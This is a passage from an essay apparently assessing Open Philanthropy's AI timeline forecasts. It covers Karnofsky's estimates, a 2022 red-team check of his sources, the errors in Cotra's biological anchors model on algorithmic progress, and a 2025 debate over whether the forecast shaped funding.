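Expecting expert readers can also distort a report. Cotra said she found herself doing "defensive writing" because she knew machine-learning specialists would read her work. She would write ten pages of reasonable theory to show that she knew the subject, although the conclusion depended much more on a messy question that no textbook covered. She tried to curb the habit. Karnofsky had similarly worried in 2016 that staff would avoid good grants that were hard to justify in public.

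Open Philanthropy later sought a wider range of critics. Carlsmith had written another report, on whether AI systems that seek power could cause a catastrophe, and his page *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* lists each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. In 2023 he added forecasts from 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Open Philanthropy paid for these too, but the forecasting company Good Judgment gathered them. People recruited for their track records are less likely to share the funder's opinions.

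### Acting without a consensus

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky combined the reports with other evidence and estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He disclosed that much of the evidence came from the organisation he helped to run. He mainly combined other people's investigations, and he still wished he had time to replicate an AI experiment.

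He also explained why nobody could simply defer to specialists on the question. AI researchers know part of the answer, but he compared relying on them alone to asking solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. Forecasting is a different skill from building AI, and the question also involves neuroscience, economics and history. He sympathised with readers who found the discussion small, homogeneous and insular, but gave three reasons why they shouldn't wait for a mature field to reach a consensus.

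**There may not be time to wait.** Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and that climate science did not yet exist. Waiting decades for the science before reducing emissions would be a very bad idea. But the urgency is part of what sceptics dispute. Someone who expects transformative AI in 200 years sees no reason to hurry, and the same argument would support acting on any alarming prediction with an early date. The argument is more convincing for inexpensive preparation, which even a 10% chance might justify, than for making AI a funder's top priority.

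Karnofsky thought publicity might expose any flaw in the hypothesis. He cited Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. He and his colleagues had first tried talking to AI researchers and economists, but could not state their case clearly enough for anyone to refute it. So they wrote the reports and commissioned the reviews, and he judged that the hypothesis survived. He thought that if better critics were ignoring it because it sounded absurd, making it more popular would attract them.

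This is a good argument for publishing a claim but a weaker one for acting on it. A popular claim also attracts supporters, especially when a large funder pays people to work on the subject, and critics who find the idea absurd may never join in. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest with prizes for the best challenges to its views on AI, and the winning entries were more sceptical of AI risk than its staff were. In the comments on *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, a staff member named Jason said that the entries had not, as a group, moved the judges' views "a ton". He also warned against treating the organisation as having a single view. The challenges may have been weak, or the judges may have been hard to persuade, and outsiders have little way of telling which.

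**Requiring expert consensus would prevent a funder from acting early.** Karnofsky accepted some risk of self-delusion "in exchange for doing the right thing when it counts most". He remembered people telling him at GiveWell that its demand for randomised trials might exclude some of the best opportunities, and he had come to agree. But a rule that lets a funder act early on true ideas also lets it act on false ones, which are probably much more common among ideas that experts have not accepted. Whether the rule is worth having depends on how many false ideas the funder would act on and how much each would cost, and Karnofsky did not estimate either.

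Karnofsky limited the argument to people who have investigated as much as is reasonable for them and still found no flaw. For most readers, that would mean spending a few hours reading reports that he described in the interview as dense and technical, so they would mostly be deciding whether to trust Open Philanthropy.

### The 2022 red-team

Simon and Vasco wrote their critique for a red-teaming competition run by Training for Good. They wanted to know whether Karnofsky's estimates followed from the sources he cited. Of the nine pieces in his summary, they analysed the three that gave probabilities of transformative AI, or something similar, arriving by particular years: a survey of AI researchers, *Bio Anchors* and *Semi-informative Priors*. They found that he had reported the numbers accurately, apart from small differences such as rounding.

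They then fitted curves to each source's probabilities for 2036 and 2100 and combined the curves in several ways. In most of these combinations, a source's weight depended on how widely its forecast was spread out:

weight of a source = (1 ÷ its variance) ÷ (the sum of 1 ÷ variance for all three sources)

The combined curve gave *Bio Anchors* 65% of the weight, the survey 30% and *Semi-informative Priors* 5%. The individual and combined curves put the chance of transformative AI between 8% and 25% by 2036, and between 18% and 80% by 2100. Karnofsky's figures for those years lay within both ranges. For 2060 the range was 11% to 42%, below his 50%. Simon and Vasco still considered his number reasonable, partly because they had not fitted the curves to any data for years near 2060.

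A formula like this gives a narrow forecast more weight than a broad one, even if the forecaster had no good reason to be so confident. The ranges are also so wide that many quite different estimates would have passed.

Their main complaint was that Karnofsky had not explained how he got from the sources to his own numbers, especially how much weight he gave each source. He summarised the three sources' estimates of the chance by 2100 as about 70%, 80% and 20%. Equal weights would give 57%, well below his two thirds, so he seems to have given the lowest estimate less weight than the others. He may have had a good reason, since he presented *Semi-informative Priors* mainly as a guide to how sceptical one should be at the outset. But readers who wanted to adjust his conclusion could not tell how much that report had affected his figures. In his guide, Muehlhauser asks authors for this kind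 of information.

Simon and Vasco also asked whether Karnofsky had overlooked research in China because of the language barrier, and whether publishing such forecasts might encourage developers to race. They thought his forecasts were more likely to calm people who followed the subject, because forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected human-level AI sooner. The exercise led to one correction, a note Karnofsky added saying that nobody had reviewed *Past AI Forecasts*. An earlier draft had recommended that he link to reviews of it or explain why there were none.

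The red-team tested whether Karnofsky's conclusion fitted his sources, but not whether the sources were right. Simon and Vasco looked up the outside reviewers' jobs and judged the reviewers credible, which is the check of credentials that Goldman recommends to novices. They did not analyse the reviews, so they could not say whether Open Philanthropy had answered the reviewers' objections. This matters most for *Bio Anchors*, because Simon and Vasco's formula gave it almost two thirds of the weight.

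## What the biological anchors forecast shows about the checking

Karnofsky also relied heavily on *Bio Anchors*. In a reply to one of its critics, he called it the "biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about when transformative AI might arrive. The report is a useful test of Open Philanthropy's checking because researchers could measure several of its inputs within a few years.

### How the forecast works

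Cotra started from the computation needed to train an AI, which researchers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Nobody knew how much transformative AI would take, so Cotra made six guesses based on biology, gave each a wide range of possible values, and weighted them by how plausible she found them.

The table gives her middle value for each guess, along with her assumptions about how quickly better methods would reduce the requirement and how far they could reduce it. A commenter copied these figures into the discussion of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025).

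| Guess | What Cotra compared the training with | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Time for the requirement to halve | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one human brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learning tasks that last seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
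| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learning tasks that last hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network learning tasks that last up to years | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

Cotra then projected how much computation the richest AI project could afford, which depends on the price of computing and on how much companies will spend. For each year, the forecast is:

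P(affordable by that year) = P(FLOP needed with that year's methods ≤ FLOP someone can buy that year)

Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's first review of the report, *Biological Anchors*. She rounded her median to about 2050 and considered medians from 2040 to 2090 defensible.

Karnofsky had not done this research himself, but he could follow Cotra's argument, disagree with a weight and see how the date changed. A reader could do none of this with the private conversations behind his 2016 estimate. "Non-trust-based" is fair if it means that he was judging an argument rather than someone's opinion. But he didn't meet the standard he set for a minimal-trust investigation, because he still relied on Cotra for the inputs, and she relied on other people for some of them.

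### A date or an upper bound?

Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, attacked the method in a 2021 essay. He argued that the first transformative AI would probably use computation in ways that Cotra's model did not describe, so her estimates of how many parameters and training examples it would need might not apply. He thought earlier forecasters had made the same mistake when they predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the year a computer could match the brain's processing power.

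Karnofsky replied that the report did not depend on AI developers using today's methods. He read it as a soft upper bound, because by the time someone can afford to build transformative AI by brute force, someone has probably built it, either that way or more cheaply. A new method would make AI arrive sooner, which is consistent with an upper bound. He made the same case in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), where he accepted most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out.

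Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. A bound holds only if the brute-force approach would work at all, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stall not far beyond GPT-3.

Karnofsky answers the complaint that Cotra ignored new methods, but his reply raises a problem for his own estimate. Anyone who treats 2050 as a soft upper bound should expect transformative AI somewhat before that. Cotra treated her median as a rough central estimate because she thought other obstacles, such as a shortage of training data, could cause delays. Karnofsky put the 50% mark later still, at about 2060, explaining that he tends to adjust towards later dates because surprising claims carry a burden of proof. That habit is reasonable when arguing with sceptics, but for a funder, expecting AI too late can do as much harm as expecting it too early.

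Brute force has worked better than Yudkowsky expected. METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that this length doubles in less than four months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks. The figure was about one hour in March 2025.

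These models differ from GPT-3 in more than size, however. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander counts one relevant change since 2020, the discovery around 2024 that models do better if they use more computation while answering. He thinks this change is too small to be the revolution Yudkowsky had in mind. One respondent argued that it was that kind of change, since it explains much of the recent acceleration and Cotra had not modelled it. A commenter objected that the extra thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace growth in training for long. Either way, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates looked too late, though so far AI has advanced quickly mostly through the approach he doubted.

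### The input that failed

Cotra's forecast had four main components: the computation needed with 2020 methods, algorithmic progress, the price of computing, and spending. Algorithmic progress means better methods that let an AI reach the same performance with less computation. Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research" into its trends and had spent less time on it than on any other component.

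Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They rebuilt six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was Grace's 2013 paper on six areas of computing. She did not examine it in detail, but Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who knew the results, told her they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Karnofsky was therefore trusting Cotra, who was trusting Christiano's reading of Grace.

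Cotra then assumed slower progress than the 2020 paper had found. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow test such as image recognition, but could not do that for a transformative AI that did not yet exist. Such an AI might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" here, and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

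They would have been right. Alexander used a 2025 comparison by John Crox, which checked a later version of the model against data from the research group Epoch AI. By Alexander's account, Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the actual figure was 200%. The requirement halved in under eight months, while her table gave two to three and a half years.

Her downward adjustment explains only part of this error. A halving time of 16 months equals a gain of about 68% a year, so the forecast would still have been far too slow if she had used the paper's result unchanged. Alexander's explanation is that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, while the most advanced AI still had plenty of room to improve.

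Cotra had to judge whether a result from one setting applies in another, much the same question Karnofsky faced in his far longer study of bed nets.

Alexander says that Cotra did well on spending and the price of computing, and more or less predicted the enormous construction of data centres. She left out the tendency of companies to train their best models for longer. Altogether, he writes, she expected the effective computation available for training to grow 3.6-fold each year, and it grew 10.7-fold. (He also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in computation before counting better algorithms. This may be a coincidence, but if he confused the two numbers, the forecast total needs correcting.)

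A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that transformative AI needs 10¹¹ times as much effective computation as GPT-3, which is close to Cotra's medium-horizon guess. The time to close the gap is:

years = log(10¹¹) ÷ log(yearly growth)

This takes about 20 years at 3.6-fold growth and about 11 at 10.7-fold. If only the algorithmic figure changes, from 30% to 200%, it takes 12 years. Cotra's median was later than the 20-year figure implies because she expected spending growth to slow eventually and algorithmic progress to reach a limit. The limits she set on algorithmic progress were probably a mistake as well. With a gain of 200% a year, the 100-fold reduction she allowed for her two lowest guesses would be used up in little more than four years.

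By contrast, if Cotra had overestimated the computation needed by a factor of ten, the date would move by less than two years at the growth rate she assumed. She would have had to overestimate it about 20,000-fold to move the date as much as the error about algorithms did.

Much of the public argument was nevertheless about the biological guesses. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, accounted for more than 90% of the computation in the evolution guess. The reply to Alexander took this as a sign that the whole process for generating guesses had lost touch with reality, so averaging the results could not help. Alexander answers that the extreme guesses cancel out, and that the date hardly changes if he keeps only the most plausible guess, which assumes a human-sized brain learning tasks that last hours or days. He admits that this could have been luck. The criticism of the method is fair, since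 bad guesses may not cancel, but they don't seem to have caused this error.

The forecast has not failed yet. In the 2025 discussion, Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow by 20–30% a year. He still considered a median of about 2050 reasonable and put his own at about 2045. That is a fair defence of the date, but the estimate of algorithmic progress was wrong regardless of when transformative AI arrives. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022.

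### Who noticed

Open Philanthropy's system of reports and reviews worked in one respect, because Cotra told readers exactly where her work was least thorough, as Muehlhauser's guide recommends. But disclosing gaps helps only if someone then does the missing work.

The critics Alexander credits with seeing the problem were not writing reviews for Open Philanthropy. One of them, the blogger Nostalgebraist, mainly complained that the forecast depended on computing continuing to get cheaper. Almost as an aside, Nostalgebraist quoted Cotra's admission about algorithmic progress and praised her for it, but objected that "she spent time on the wrong things".

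The other was Marius Hobbhahn. Simon and Vasco list him among the report's reviewers, but he made this criticism in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, an essay intended for a prize offered by a different funder, FTX. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, and he thought the model was overconfident because it treated the rate of improvement as a single number instead of a range. He had two more years of data than Cotra. He says he collected all his disagreements with the report, not only the ones that led to earlier dates. In December 2023 he added that his median for transformative AI was now 2030 or earlier, even sooner than in his aggressive forecast.

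David Roodman, Cotra's colleague, had reviewed a draft in April 2020. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he mainly criticized the draft's "ecumenical" approach, which mixed several frameworks. This objection to the model's structure is sensible, but if Alexander is right that the guesses cancel out, fixing the structure would not have changed the date much.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the scenario *AI 2027*, did something closer to a minimal-trust investigation. He recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, thinking about each number and changing the ones he disagreed with, which gave him a median forecast of around 2030. He thought she had overestimated the computation needed in 2020 and worried that the requirement would fall faster than she projected. He still considered her report the best thing anyone had written on the subject.

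Yudkowsky asked why, if the same model can produce either 2030 or 2050, people don't admit that the intuition comes first and the numbers afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. People can still choose convenient numbers in a spreadsheet, but they have to choose each one separately, and others can then check those choices against data, as Crox's comparison did five years later.

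Alexander's lesson is more technical. Cotra let readers vary her inputs, but if she had given each one a range, a formal analysis might have shown that the result depended heavily on algorithmic progress. Open Philanthropy would then have had a good reason to commission a report on that subject, as it did for the brain's computing power.

In the 2025 discussion, one of the report's defenders, apparently Rohin Shah, who had also reviewed it, gave a different explanation. He thought Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she left out how AI would speed up AI research before it became transformative. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added this effect, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander thought the effect was too recent to explain the gap that had opened by 2025. He seems right on the evidence from those years, although Shah's explanation may become more important later.

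### Did the forecast control the money?

Yudkowsky started the December 2025 discussion because he believed that people had acted on the error. He thought Open Philanthropy had based its funding on a median timeline of about 30 years and a chance of "utter AI ruin" below 10%, and had promoted these views at the expense of ones he considered saner. He recalled its staff telling him that the reports by Cotra and Joe Carlsmith represented the worldview that would decide MIRI's chances of a grant. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding or publicity before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and did not count tolerance of dissent inside the organisation as such evidence.

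Respondents mostly disputed the claim about funding. A commenter named Buck said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with earlier dates and higher risks than Yudkowsky described, because staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. He cited as evidence the weight that Karnofsky's 2016 essay gave to the 10% chance by 2036.

Another reply, evidently from Karnofsky, said that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50% and grants that his earlier timelines may count as bad. But he argued that a poor prediction need not lead to poor decisions, just as a trader can make good trades without working out the full range of future prices. He thought that doing what the people with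 the shortest timelines wanted would often have been worse, since many of them wanted less work on policy.

This answers the strongest version of Yudkowsky's charge, that the 2050 median determined the grants. It is weaker evidence that the median had no influence. Most of it comes from people recalling and defending their own decisions or those of a funder they had worked with, and Buck acknowledged supporting only some of his claims. A review of the grants themselves would be more convincing.

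Yudkowsky's claim about "Oxford EAs", effective altruists based in Oxford, held up less well. Toby Ord reported an exercise he had run in 2017 with staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median dates for human-level AI were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three people), 2035, 2054 and 2079. William MacAskill remembered that close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff often expected AI in 10 to 20 years, and that people around the organisation generally had shorter timelines than Cotra's report.

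This result is awkward for the worldview investigations, because Open Philanthropy had wanted Cotra's report to replace informal opinions like these, and so far the opinions look closer to the truth. But the opinions were not reliable either. MacAskill also remembered leading researchers arguing in 2017 for five-year timelines, which were clearly too short.

Yudkowsky also suspected that Open Philanthropy had attracted people who told it what it wanted to hear, including the superforecasters it paid. One commenter replied that the superforecasters had erred by predicting too little progress, whereas trying to please the funder would have led them to predict much faster progress. *Bio Anchors* had predicted training runs costing $1 billion in 2025. In 2022, superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and thought the cost would reach only $300 million by 2050. Yudkowsky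 answered that a funder can signal that it welcomes disagreement in only one direction, and he noted that the winning entries in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest had argued for longer timelines and lower risk.

The respondents conceded most on deference. Shah accepted Yudkowsky's summary of Open Philanthropy's beliefs around 2020, although he thought it left out a lot of detail. He recalled that when he was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, an Open Philanthropy staff member refused to tell the centre's researchers their view on some question because they did not want grantees to copy it. Shah found this frustrating and argued that the researchers were too opinionated to copy it, though he allowed that some might have conformed anyway. He said that other communities certainly deferred to Open Philanthropy, probably more because of its reputation for good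 thinking than because of its money. He said that Yudkowsky's admirers deferred to Yudkowsky in the same way, and thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

A single anecdote cannot show how often staff kept their views to themselves. Staying quiet about timelines in conversation could not have achieved much either, because anyone could read Cotra's median in a public report that Hobbhahn described as the "canonical model that many people refer to".
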